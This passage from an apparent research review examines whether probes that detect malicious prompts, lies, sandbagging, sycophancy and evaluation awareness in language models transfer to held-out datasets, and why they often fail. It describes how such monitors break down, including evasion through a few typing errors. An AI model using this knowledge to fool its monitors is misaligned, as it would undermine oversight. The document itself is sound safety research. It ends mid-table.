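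David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, repeated the test with 29 datasets. Their linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.998 in cross-validation to an average of 0.814 on the held-out datasets where AUROC could be calculated. The probe also flagged 99.6% of the prompts in APIGen-MT, a dataset of harmless conversations in which a model uses tools. This supports the first study's result, but the two studies aren't independent, because they share an author, a company and many of their datasets.

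### Narrower and wider tests

Some researchers train a probe on one dataset and test it on each of the others. Yoo and Skapars did this, training on role-play and testing on three other deception datasets. This design can show which kinds of deception transfer to which, but a probe trained on only one dataset can't separate the behaviour from that dataset's quirks. Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing trains the probe on several datasets, whose surface cues may conflict. If deceptive answers are lists in one training dataset and prose in another, format no longer predicts the label, so the probe is less likely to rely on it.

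This advantage shrinks when there are few datasets. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) reports a test of hallucination detectors, which look for false statements that a model presents as fact. The test used three question-answering datasets, so each fold had only two for training. Both the linear probe and the proposed alternative transferred poorly, and only the fold that held out TriviaQA gave a clearly meaningful result. The datasets differed in answer format and type of error, and two training sets may be too few to cover that variation.

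A researcher can also hold out a whole category of datasets at once. When Fomin did this, overall accuracy fell by a further 2.6 points and pooled AUROC by 2.8. The largest drop was for plain harmful requests, where accuracy fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. It fell from 94.2% to 90.5% on harmless prompts, and by one point or less on jailbreaks and on injections hidden in other material. The harmful-request category has only two datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, which lie close together in activation space. Under LODO, each was tested with the other still in the training data. The 71.1% therefore describes accuracy on a new dataset of a familiar kind, while 44.6% is a better guide to accuracy on an unfamiliar kind. Accuracy on LLMail, a set of attacks in emails, rose by 9.9 points when Fomin also removed the other two datasets of hidden injections from the training data.

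### Datasets with one class, and pooled scores

AUROC compares examples with the behaviour (positives) to examples without it (negatives), so it is undefined for a dataset with only one class. Such datasets are common, making up 11 of Fomin's 17 folds and 22 of the 29 in *Latent Undertow*. Accuracy at a fixed threshold is still meaningful for them. On an all-malicious dataset it is the share of attacks caught, and on an all-harmless one it is the share of prompts that raise no false alarm.

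There are two ways to turn the folds into one AUROC. A researcher can calculate it for each dataset that has both classes and take the average, or pool the scores from all folds and calculate it once. The two methods can disagree even when the probe makes no ranking errors within any dataset. Suppose the held-out scores are as follows:

- In dataset 1, the positives score 0.4 and 0.5 and the negatives score 0.1 and 0.2.
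- In dataset 2, the positives score 0.9 and 0.95 and the negatives score 0.6 and 0.7.

Each dataset has an AUROC of 1.0 on its own. Pooling them creates 16 pairs of one positive and one negative. The two positives from dataset 2 score higher than all four negatives, which makes eight correct pairs. The two positives from dataset 1 score higher than only the two negatives from their own dataset, which makes four more. The pooled AUROC is 12/16, or 0.75.

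In general,

pooled AUROC = Σₐ Σ_b (Pₐ N_b / PN) · A_ab

where Pₐ is the number of positives in dataset a, N_b the number of negatives in dataset b, and P and N are the totals over all datasets. A_ab is the chance that a random positive from a outscores a random negative from b. An average over datasets uses only the terms in which a and b are the same. In the example, all four terms have a weight of ¼, three of the A values are 1, and the comparison of dataset 1's positives with dataset 2's negatives gives 0.

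Pooling can also inflate a probe's AUROC. Suppose two datasets are the same size, one 90% positive with every score between 0.7 and 0.9, the other 10% positive with every score between 0.1 and 0.3. If the scores are unrelated to the labels within each dataset, both AUROCs are 0.5. The pooled AUROC is still 0.90, because most positives come from the high-scoring dataset and most negatives from the low-scoring one. Fomin's 0.912 is pooled, so it includes many comparisons between datasets. Within the six datasets that have both classes, AUROC under LODO ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

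The choice of method changed the ranking of the five probes in *Latent Undertow*. In the table, "pooled" covers the seven datasets that contain both classes, and accuracy covers all 29.

| Probe | Average AUROC per dataset | Pooled AUROC | Accuracy at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token of the message | 0.814 | 0.796 | 77.5% |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | 0.863 | 0.845 | 80.0% |
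| Small neural network, all tokens | 0.844 | 0.747 | 79.8% |
| Attention probe, all tokens | 0.918 | 0.810 | 81.0% |
| Multi-head maximum, all tokens | 0.879 | 0.839 | 82.1% |

A different probe comes first in each column. The attention probe ranks prompts best within a dataset, but its scores are less comparable across folds.

Part of the disagreement matters for a monitor, which has to use one threshold for all inputs. In the small example, a threshold of 0.55 would flag all of dataset 2 and none of dataset 1. But LODO also adds differences in scale that a deployed monitor wouldn't have, because each fold's scores come from a separately trained probe. For this reason, the scikit-learn documentation warns against using predictions pooled from several models to measure how well a model generalises.

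Pooling has a further bias. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, examined tests that hold out a single example at a time. If a share μ of N examples are positive, removing one example with label y leaves a positive share of

(μN − y) / (N − 1)

so the share falls slightly when the held-out example is positive and rises slightly when it is negative. Models that are unsure tend to predict something close to the training share, which gives held-out positives slightly lower scores than held-out negatives. On random data, where a fair test would give 0.5, logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.23.

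With randomly chosen folds, the bias shrinks as the folds get larger. In LODO it may not, because a large fold can have only one class. In Fomin's collection, about 41% of the training prompts are malicious when Mosscap is held out and about 52% when Enron is. Fomin gave both classes equal total weight in training, which should remove most of this effect. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) notes that averaging AUROC over folds avoids the bias altogether but gives noisier estimates when the datasets are small. For a question about directions, the most informative report lists the AUROC for each dataset, along with detection and false-alarm rates at one threshold.

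### How information leaks from the held-out dataset

Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing only works if the held-out dataset has no influence on the probe. *Beyond the Fold* (2026), a study of software that recognises facial movements, gives a strict version of this rule. It bars training on the held-out examples or their statistics, and using the examples to choose settings or calibrate a threshold.

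The easiest mistake is to choose the layer by looking at the held-out scores. Fomin tried seven combinations of layer and token position on Llama-3.1-8B. Average LODO accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 82.3%, and accuracy on LLMail alone ranged from 24.1% to 84.0%. Picking the best combination separately for each held-out dataset would raise the average from 81.8%, the result for the combination used in the main results, to about 85.1% without improving the probe.

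Fomin's comparison of four models has a mild form of this leak, because it uses the layer and position with the best overall LODO accuracy for each model. The effect on the Llama result is probably negligible, since Fomin reported the last layer even though layer 27 did slightly better. For the other three models, the leak would inflate LODO accuracy, so the true gaps may be somewhat larger than reported.

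Using test data to choose the penalty on large weights or other training settings leaks information in the same way. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured the effect by selecting settings once with data from the training domains and once with data from the test domain. Selecting on the test domain raised the average accuracy of plain training on the combined data from 67.0% to 68.9%. It raised the accuracy of one specialised algorithm from 51.8% to 70.2% on coloured digits whose colours are misleading in the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this kind of selection a valid benchmark, and ask researchers who use it to label the results "oracle". Natarajan and colleagues use the label in their deception study when they run every probe on a dataset and report the best. Their single best all-round probe also depends partly on the test data, since they chose it with 50 examples set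 aside from each of three evaluation datasets.

A clean alternative is to choose settings with a second round of LODO inside the training data. With 17 datasets, this means training a probe without each possible pair, which adds 136 probes for every setting considered. That is practical for logistic regression. Bajwa and Poesio chose a layer by cross-validation, which is simpler and also kept their evaluation sets out of the choice.

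The threshold should also be set without using the held-out dataset. In Fomin's study, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets, and tuning it on each held-out dataset would hide that problem. David and colleagues kept it at 0.5 for every fold when they measured accuracy under LODO. They argue that tuning it for each fold would test the probe together with a calibrator for the new data, which a monitor would not have for an unfamiliar kind of prompt. Rescaling the activations can also leak information about the held-out dataset if the averages and variances include its examples. Yoo and Skapars avoided this by rescaling all their test sets with the averages and variances from the role-play data.

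Duplicates can also leak test data into training, because holding out one dataset does not hide text that also appears in another. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless prompts shared between all-harmless datasets. These would make the probe's false-alarm rate under LODO look lower than it is on new text. *Latent Undertow* lists the same repository as the source of two of its 29 datasets, both made up of programming exercises. If the list is correct, each was in effect training data for the other. The linear probe classified over 99% of both correctly. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found a version of the problem in a popular image benchmark whose domains contained the same handwritten digits at different angles, and they gave each domain its own digits.

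Datasets can overlap even when they share no examples. Gandalf and Mosscap, which Fomin merged, both consist of attempts to extract a password, and in Fomin's version they have the same system prompt. Two of the deception datasets that Yoo and Skapars used are versions of the insider-trading scenario, so a LODO test that treated them as separate would train on one and test on the other. Yoo and Skapars avoided this by training only on role-play. Datasets that share an author, a template or a scenario are best treated as one and held out together, though this doesn't rule out a surface cue that appears in every dataset.

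Information about the held-out data can also leak through a researcher's decisions if they are made after seeing results. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) describes a good precaution. Its classifiers predict what kind of data a model was fine-tuned on from the small set of weights that fine-tuning adds. The assignment of datasets to folds, the classifiers and the scoring script were all fixed before any fine-tuning began, and the final script was run once.

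### Looking for the cause of the gap

To explain the gap, Fomin first shows that a probe can easily tell the datasets apart. A logistic regression trained to identify a prompt's source dataset from its last-layer activation was right 89.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 96.6% with features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of mostly zero entries, each ideally standing for one concept. Guessing at random among the 18 datasets would be right about 5.6% of the time.

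Most of the datasets in this benchmark have only one class, so knowing a prompt's source helps a lot in predicting its label. Based on the sizes and malicious shares of the 17 merged datasets, a classifier that recognised every prompt's source and scored each prompt by that source's malicious share would have an AUROC of about 0.97 in cross-validation. It would reach that score without distinguishing any attack from a harmless prompt in the same dataset. This strategy fails under LODO because the held-out source is new, but it doesn't explain the whole gap between cross-validation and LODO. Fomin also compared the two methods on only the datasets with both classes, leaving out one that is 95% malicious, and still found a gap of 12.5 points.

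To find the features responsible, Fomin trained a second probe on the sparse autoencoder's features and measured how well each feature's weight survived the loss of a dataset. If wⱼ is the weight of feature j when the probe trains on everything, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight without dataset i, the *retention* of the feature is

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

A value near 1 means the feature keeps nearly all its weight whichever dataset is left out. A value near 0 means it loses almost all its weight when at least one of the datasets is left out, and a negative value means the weight changes sign. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out.

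Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 on Google's Gemma-3-27B. The count depends heavily on the cut-off. On Llama it would be 7 with a cut-off of 0.3 and 28 with 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were noticeably more active on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so a check of activity alone would have passed them as good attack features.

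A feature can have low retention without being a shortcut. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a feature that correctly identifies this attack will lose its weight when that dataset is left out. When Fomin removed all 14 features labelled as shortcuts from the probe, average AUROC on the held-out datasets with both classes went from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features evidently made up for the loss, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

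Fomin regards a projection test as more direct evidence. The classifier that names the source has a weight vector for each of the 17 datasets. Fomin found the 16 directions that best summarise these vectors and removed them from every activation before training the malicious-prompt probe again. With the 16 directions as the columns of a matrix V, at right angles to each other and of length 1, the new activation is

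h′ = h − VVᵀh

Removing the directions that identify the source dataset lowered LODO accuracy by 1.75 points. If the probe did poorly on held-out datasets because of separate directions that only identify the source, removing them should have raised accuracy. Removing 16 random directions changed accuracy by 0.02 points on average over ten attempts, so having fewer dimensions does not by itself explain the drop. The changes on single datasets were much larger, with a gain of 21.4 points on LLMail and a loss of 34.4 on InjecAgent.

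A second measurement supports the same conclusion. About 9.2% of the squared length of the original probe's weight vector lies within those 16 directions, compared with an expected 0.4% (16/4,096) for random directions. Fomin concludes that the directions that identify the source partly overlap with those that identify attacks, but adds that this does not prove a causal link. Some overlap would be expected on this benchmark even if the probe were sound, because 11 of the 17 datasets have only one class, so a direction that tracks malicious intent would also help to identify the source.

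Seven attempts to close the gap had little effect. All of them used Llama-3.1-8B except the last.

| Fix | Change in LODO accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Training features from which a second classifier cannot identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 source-identifying directions | −1.75 |
| Weighting examples by 1 / dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weighting examples by 1 / square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
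| Giving each attack category equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless examples within datasets | 0.0 |
| Setting the 22 shortcut features to zero, on Gemma-3-27B | +0.7 |

Fomin did not tune these methods exhaustively, and the first was unstable from one run to the next, so a better version might exist. But the results match what Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found with images, where specialised algorithms performed little better than plain training on varied data.

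Even with good LODO results, deploying a probe carries two risks. First, if the datasets resemble each other more than they resemble real traffic, LODO will overestimate the probe's performance, and if they are odder than real traffic, it may underestimate it. Second, attackers may deliberately evade the probe, which LODO doesn't test because its attacks were written without this probe in mind. Fomin makes both points and recommends separate tests with attackers who adapt. Evasion may take very little skill. In *Latent Undertow*, about three ordinary typing errors per message reduced the share of attacks that a linear probe caught from 97.4% to 85.4%, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, even though the probe had trained on other examples from the same datasets.

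## What happened when truth and deception probes met new datasets

Fomin's malicious-prompt probes lost accuracy on held-out datasets but usually stayed well above chance. Results for truth and deception probes vary more. Some transfer almost perfectly from one subject to another, while others rank lies below honest answers on a new dataset.

### Truth probes

An early comparison, from 2024, gave fairly encouraging results. It trained about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13B-chat, using eight training methods, 18 datasets and ten layers, and tested each probe on every dataset. Each probe was scored by its *recovered accuracy*, which is its accuracy on a new dataset as a percentage of roughly the best accuracy achievable by training on that dataset directly. Of the probes from layer 13 upwards, 36% had a recovered accuracy above 80%. The best, a difference-in-means probe trained on questions about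 which category a text belongs to, reached 92.8%.

These percentages are shares of a reference accuracy, so the probes' actual accuracy is lower. If the reference accuracy is 90%, a probe that recovers 80% of it is right 72% of the time, and guessing between two answers would recover 56%. The datasets also fell into three clusters that matched the three papers they came from. Each paper had its own question format, so some of the transfer was between similar-looking prompts. The Fisher discriminant did better than the difference in means on the dataset it was trained on and worse on others, as in the two-coordinate example.

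A year later, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reached a much more negative conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They had three small open models answer questions from seven datasets, used another language model to mark the answers right or wrong, and trained a logistic regression on each dataset to predict the mark. The probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions, but transferred poorly between general knowledge, biology and mathematics. Training on six datasets did not solve the problem when the probe was tested on the seventh, and neither did replacing the linear probe with a mixture of 16 small neural networks.

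The thresholds also failed on unseen tasks, where the six-dataset probes accepted an average of 34% of wrong answers as correct, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of tests. The most cautious calibration method that Azizian and colleagues tried cut the average to 9%, but the probes then accepted only 24% of correct answers.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found much better transfer with simple statements. They collected true and false claims of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

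The same probes failed on two other datasets, with AUROCs of about 0.55. One contained sycophantic lies, in which the model abandoned its earlier answer to a science question after a user with impressive credentials preferred a different one. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues call this *expectation-inverted* lying, because the user expects falsehoods, so a true statement counts as the lie.

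The good and bad results partly concern different things. Azizian and colleagues probed for whether the model's own answer was correct, and a model can be wrong without representing its answer as false. Their probes may have detected the model's confidence, which could well be represented differently in arithmetic and biology. The five kinds of statement, by contrast, were mostly basic claims that the model probably represented correctly as true or false.

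### Deception probes

The results are worse for deception. One test used three datasets that Apollo Research had released with its deception probe: role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging. Five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters read the same replies, which Llama-3.3-70B had written. For each model, a logistic regression trained on one dataset was tested on the other two. The average AUROC within a dataset was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. The average across the 30 transfers between datasets was 0.468.

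Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, ran a similar test on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, using three datasets. The first contains false answers given on instruction, the second contains characters who deceive, and the third contains answers that contradict what the model appears to believe. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on held-out examples from the dataset it was trained on. The table shows the AUROCs on the other two.

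| Trained on → tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies → role-play | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Instructed lies → contradicted beliefs | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Role-play → instructed lies | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Role-play → contradicted beliefs | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs → instructed lies | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
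| Contradicted beliefs → role-play | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Transfer often works in only one direction. At 12B, a probe trained on role-play scores 0.859 on instructed lies, but a probe trained on instructed lies scores 0.443 on role-play. This could happen if the role-play probe uses several cues, one of which also appears in instructed lies, while the strongest cue in instructed lies is absent from role-play.

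Other results are better. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.99 on the type of lie a probe was trained on and 0.67 on new types. Yoo and Skapars's role-play probe, which did poorly on sandbagging, got 0.874 and 0.706 on two versions of the insider-trading scenario. The Apollo probe transferred well from simple facts to both insider trading and sandbagging.

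### What an AUROC below 0.5 means

In the five-model test, the probes trained on role-play did remarkably badly on sandbagging:

| Model | AUROC | AUROC with the sign reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.205 | 0.795 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.221 | 0.779 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.157 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.186 | 0.814 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.273 | 0.727 |

An AUROC of 0.157 means that the honest answer scores higher than the deceptive one in 84.3% of pairs (ignoring ties), so multiplying every score by −1 would raise the AUROC to 0.843. The direction separates honest from deceptive answers fairly well on the new dataset, but with the wrong sign. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the standard errors were at most 0.016.

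Reversing the probe's sign, as in the table's last column, isn't a usable fix, because nobody can know that the sign needs reversing without labelled examples of sandbagging. On this dataset, a monitor that used the probe as trained would flag honest answers before sandbagged ones.

Reversals also make averages hard to interpret. A probe that scores 0.2 on one dataset and 0.8 on another averages 0.5, although its scores are informative on both. The average of 0.468 over 30 transfers therefore does not mean that the probes were typically uninformative.

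*The Geometry of Lies* points out that a single sign reversal during training can lower the average transfer score further. Suppose a fixed direction has an AUROC of 0.8 on datasets A, B and C and 0.4 on D, an average of 0.7. If training determines only the sign of this direction, a probe trained on A, B or C will keep the sign. A probe trained on D will reverse it and score 0.2 on each of the other three datasets. The average over all 12 transfers from one dataset to another is then only 0.55, although the probes differ only in sign.

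The five-model test did not establish what caused the reversal. The role-play data is free-form dialogue and the sandbagging data is multiple-choice answers, so a feature of format or style could easily correlate with deception in opposite directions in the two datasets. Even the 1-billion-parameter model's sandbagging probe scored at least 0.99 on its own dataset, which suggests that the dataset contains an easy cue. The reversal does not occur every time with the same model. Yoo and Skapars also trained a probe on role-play and tested it on sandbagging in Llama-3.1-8B, but they used a different procedure and got 0.606 instead of 0.157.

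### Whether the datasets share a direction

The simplest explanation for poor transfer is that the model has no direction common to the datasets. Azizian and colleagues base their case for this partly on the angles between probes. Most pairs had a cosine below 0.5, but the closest pair, from two sets of general-knowledge questions, had a cosine above 0.7 and transferred well. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports even wider angles between the directions for science, biology and common-misconception questions, with no cosine above 0.31 in any of five models.

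A low cosine is weak evidence that two probes differ, however, because activations vary much more along some directions than along others. Suppose an activation has three uncorrelated entries with standard deviations of 10, 0.1 and 0.1. The weight vectors (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have a cosine of 0.1, so they are nearly at right angles. But the first entry dominates both sets of scores, so the scores have a correlation of 0.999 and the two vectors are, for practical purposes, the same probe.

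Ying and colleagues allow for this by using a *Mahalanobis cosine*,

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

where a and b are the two weight vectors and Σ is here the covariance of all the test activations. It accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC between their datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. That is less surprising than it looks. The formula gives exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and a probe whose scores closely match those of a probe trained on the test dataset will naturally do well there. It also can't predict transfer to an unlabelled dataset, since computing it requires a probe trained on that dataset. But it does undermine arguments that start from ordinary cosines.

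A probe can fail completely on a new dataset even when one direction works for both the old and new data. Ying and colleagues cite Bürger and colleagues (2024), who traced the failures on negated statements to a two-dimensional truth subspace. In a simple version, let t be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let p be 1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The activation has two entries, t and 2tp. On plain statements, both entries indicate truth, and a probe that weights them equally gives a score of 3t. On negated statements, the same probe gives t − 2t = −t, so it ranks every false statement above every true one and has an AUROC of 0. The first entry alone classifies every statement correctly, and training on both kinds of statement would reveal this shared direction.

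Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all their domains, including sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies, and it did about as well on each as the best specialised probe. They concluded that a general truth direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it. Azizian and colleagues also trained a joint probe on their seven datasets, and it fell only slightly short of the specialised ones, but they drew the opposite conclusion.

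Their reason was that adding up the seven separate weight vectors worked about as well as joint training. This can happen without any shared representation. If the label depends only on the first entry in one dataset and only on the second entry in another, and the unused entry is always zero, the direction (1, 1) separates both datasets perfectly. It would be useless on a third dataset whose label depends on a third entry. A good joint probe thus shows that one direction can cover all the datasets it was trained on, but held-out datasets are needed to test whether that direction reflects something general. Without joint training, probes transferred well on simple statements but not on the question-answering tasks.

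There may also be more than one general direction. Ying and colleagues repeatedly trained a joint probe and removed its direction from the activations before training the next. The first five directions, all at right angles to one another, each had high accuracy across the domains. After they removed these and the directions shared by smaller groups of domains, new probes still worked on the domain they were trained on but fell to near chance on others. This model seems to represent truth along some directions that are broadly shared and others that are specific to a domain, and an ordinary probe mixes them.

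Kumar also rejects the idea of a single deception direction, but on weaker grounds. A probe limited to the direction in which the activations varied most had an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.80, while one that used the top five such directions exceeded 0.90 in every model. But the direction of greatest variation may not be the one that best separates the classes. A linear probe on any number of directions also combines them into one weight vector, so its success shows that a single well-chosen direction is enough within that dataset. The evidence against a universal direction comes from the transfer table.

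A second test in the same paper applied principal component analysis to the differences between deceptive and honest activations. It found no significant component when compared with the same differences after their signs were randomly flipped. This test was very unlikely to detect a shared direction, because principal component analysis normally subtracts the average difference, which is the part common to all pairs. Randomly flipping the signs turns that common part into extra variation, so a strong shared direction raises the threshold for significance.

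### Narrow training data and small models

If a suitable direction exists but the probe misses it, better training data should help. In Yoo and Skapars's sandbagging result, the role-play probe missed information that was present, and the insider-trading result was similar. A probe trained on one insider-trading dataset, and limited to the 100 directions in which role-play activations varied most, reached 0.950, compared with 0.706 for the role-play probe.

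More training examples of the same kind do not solve this. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, performance on new types of lie held steady up to about 560 training examples and then declined slightly, while performance on the training type kept rising. Training on more varied datasets is more promising. Ying and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2024), who found that truth probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on other datasets, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly. The six training datasets that Azizian and colleagues used may have been too few.

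Kumar tested a narrower kind of variety by asking the models to answer in different styles, such as that of a pirate or a small child. The instructed-lies probe on the 27B model fell to an average AUROC of 0.485. A new probe trained on four of the styles scored 0.983 on four others. Kumar credits the added styles for the improvement, but the second experiment also used a different layer, where a probe trained without them already scored 0.921. The fairer measure of their effect is the rise from 0.921 to 0.983, a useful but much smaller gain. The test data were also still instructed lies, so the experiment does not show whether varied styles would help with other kinds of deception.

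The failures in the transfer table don't seem to be due to a poor choice of layer. When Kumar retrained the probes at the layer that worked best for the target dataset, average AUROC fell by 0.048 at 12B and 0.028 at 27B. These figures need some caution, because the reported averages before retraining are 0.711 and 0.602, while those in the transfer table are 0.58 and 0.42.

Small models can explain some of the bad results, but probes also did badly on larger ones. Marks and Tegmark found more general truth directions in larger models, and the Apollo probe's good results came from a 70-billion-parameter model. But among the three Llama models in the five-model test, the role-play probe was most strongly reversed on sandbagging in the largest, and in Kumar's tests the 27B model had the worst average. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* reports that making the model 25 times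 larger raised transfer AUROC by only 0.030.

### Labels that name different behaviours

Sometimes a probe fails to transfer because the same label means different things in the two datasets. In Kumar's instructed-lies data, for example, the model appeared to have answered correctly, despite the instruction to lie, in 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive. The probe on the 27B model scored 1.000 on successful lies and 0.998 on these failures to lie. It had evidently learned to detect the instruction, or some internal response to it, rather than the false answer. There is no reason to expect such a probe to detect lies that the model was not told to tell.

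*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports detector scores of 0.90 to 1.00 on deception that followed an instruction, but only 0.53 to 0.72 on spontaneous deception. One detector's score on spontaneous deception rose from 0.61 with an 8-billion-parameter model to 0.72 with a 70-billion-parameter model, while the other detector stayed near chance.

The expectation-inverted data deliberately reverses the labels, so every true statement counts as a lie. On this data, a probe that perfectly tracked literal truth would have an AUROC of 0, and one that perfectly tracked violated expectations would have an AUROC of 1. The actual result was about 0.55, which fits neither. A probe trained on this data scored about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, partly because its training labels were reversed.

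If deception is several behaviours, a specialised probe should beat a general one. Natarajan and colleagues found that the best single probe improved average AUROC by 0.032 over their baseline, while picking the best probe for each dataset improved it by 0.108. The second figure is an upper limit because it is an oracle result, which assumes the best probe for each dataset is already known.

Sycophancy has the same problem. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares giving in on facts with giving in on opinions. Their representations were more unified in Gemma-3-12B and more distinct in Llama-3.1-8B, so how closely they are related can also depend on the model.

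Two studies seem to disagree about how well probes trained on sycophancy data transfer to other datasets. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, tested such probes on true and false statements. The AUROC was 0.83 on Gemma-2-2B, 0.85 on Qwen3-8B and 0.84 on Mistral-7B, but only 0.61 on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Ying and colleagues got only about 0.60 on Llama-3.3-70B when they trained probes on sycophantic lies and tested them on definitions.

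According to the paper's appendix, the probes behind these AUROCs were logistic regressions on the full activations, the same method that Ying and colleagues used. So the explanation here cannot be Pandey's suggestion that ordinary probes overfit to the details of each task, whereas a difference in means keeps only what the tasks share.

The labels are a more likely cause of the good transfer. In Pandey's sycophancy prompts, a user proposes an answer to a trivia question and asks whether it is right. The label records whether the user is wrong, and the probe reads the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model has replied. The probe is then tested on whether it can identify false statements. Both tasks involve recognising a false claim, so good transfer is unsurprising and doesn't depend on the model being sycophantic. When Pandey trained Mistral-7B to correct users, its rate of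 sycophantic agreement fell from 28% to 2%, but the probe's AUROC on false statements fell only from 0.844 to 0.836.

Ying and colleagues kept only cases in which the model gave in to the user, and paired each with a case where the user preferred the model's original answer. The reply agrees with the user in both. Their probe averages activations over that reply, so it has to detect that the model is contradicting its earlier answer during the reply. The model gave in on only 8.5% of questions, more often when it was less confident. In some of these cases, the supposed expert may have persuaded the model, which would then have believed its new answer and not been lying. The researchers limited the data to questions on which the model had been fairly confident or correct, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

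Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, may also contribute to the disagreement. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in Llama-70B without post-training and 0.62 in the chat version. The Qwen models showed a similar change only with a stronger penalty on large weights. But the Gemma-2-2B model Pandey used is also a chat model, so post-training alone cannot explain it. Applying one probe to the same conversations at the end of the user's message and again during the reply would show how much of the disagreement comes from when the probe is applied.

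## How wording and format can produce a good held-out score

A probe can score well on a held-out dataset without detecting the behaviour. Leave-one-dataset-out testing exposes cues that work in only some datasets, such as the source signals in Fomin's collection, but it can't expose a cue that every dataset shares. In the two-coordinate example, suppose the deceptive answers are bulleted lists and the honest ones are prose in each of ten datasets. The format-only direction then has an AUROC of 1 in every fold. Fomin's retention measure wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the format feature would keep its weight whichever dataset a researcher removed.

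### One template for every subject

In a simple example from *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B about 12 facts each in geography, science and history. The prompt for honest answers was a short, direct question, while the prompt for lies was an invitation to play a fiction game in which the answer had to be false. Nyoma then trained a logistic regression on each subject and tested it on the other two. All six AUROCs were 1.000.

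Every lie used the same fiction-game template, and no honest answer did. A program that searched the prompt for the word "fiction" would have got the same six scores. A new subject changes the facts in the question but leaves this cue in place, so the test provides little evidence about deception. Nyoma makes the same point and advises caution about the result.

A later experiment in the paper changes the template to a bluffing game, in which the model has to make the user believe something false. Probes trained on one template and tested on the other had an average AUROC of 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 across families, so some of the signal survives a change of template. These probes also used a different input, each activation's similarity to 48 fixed prompts, so the fall from 1.000 isn't due to the template alone. Both templates also include a request for a falsehood, and a probe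 could transfer by detecting that request, as Kumar's instructed-lies probe seems to have done.

Prompt length is another possible cue, since the lying prompts were longer. Nyoma added filler to the honest prompts until the lengths matched. Transfer between the Qwen and SmolLM2 model families was still 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. The filler affected Phi-3 unusually strongly, so Nyoma could not determine whether the original 0.96 depended on length.

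### Benchmark format and evaluation awareness

A similar problem affects probes for evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and real user requests. Benchmark questions tend to have a rigid layout, often with lettered options, whereas user requests are free-form. A probe that detects the layout will transfer to any new benchmark with a similar layout.

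Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated format from context with four sets of prompts: ordinary benchmark questions, casual user requests, user requests that the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote as benchmark questions, and casual evaluation prompts taken from the opening lines of dialogues in the MuTual benchmark. The standard probe, a logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B, was trained only on the first two sets. The paired probe was trained on all four, so format no longer predicted the label. The table shows the share of each set that the probes classified as evaluation.

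| Prompts | Format | Intended context | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Benchmark | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
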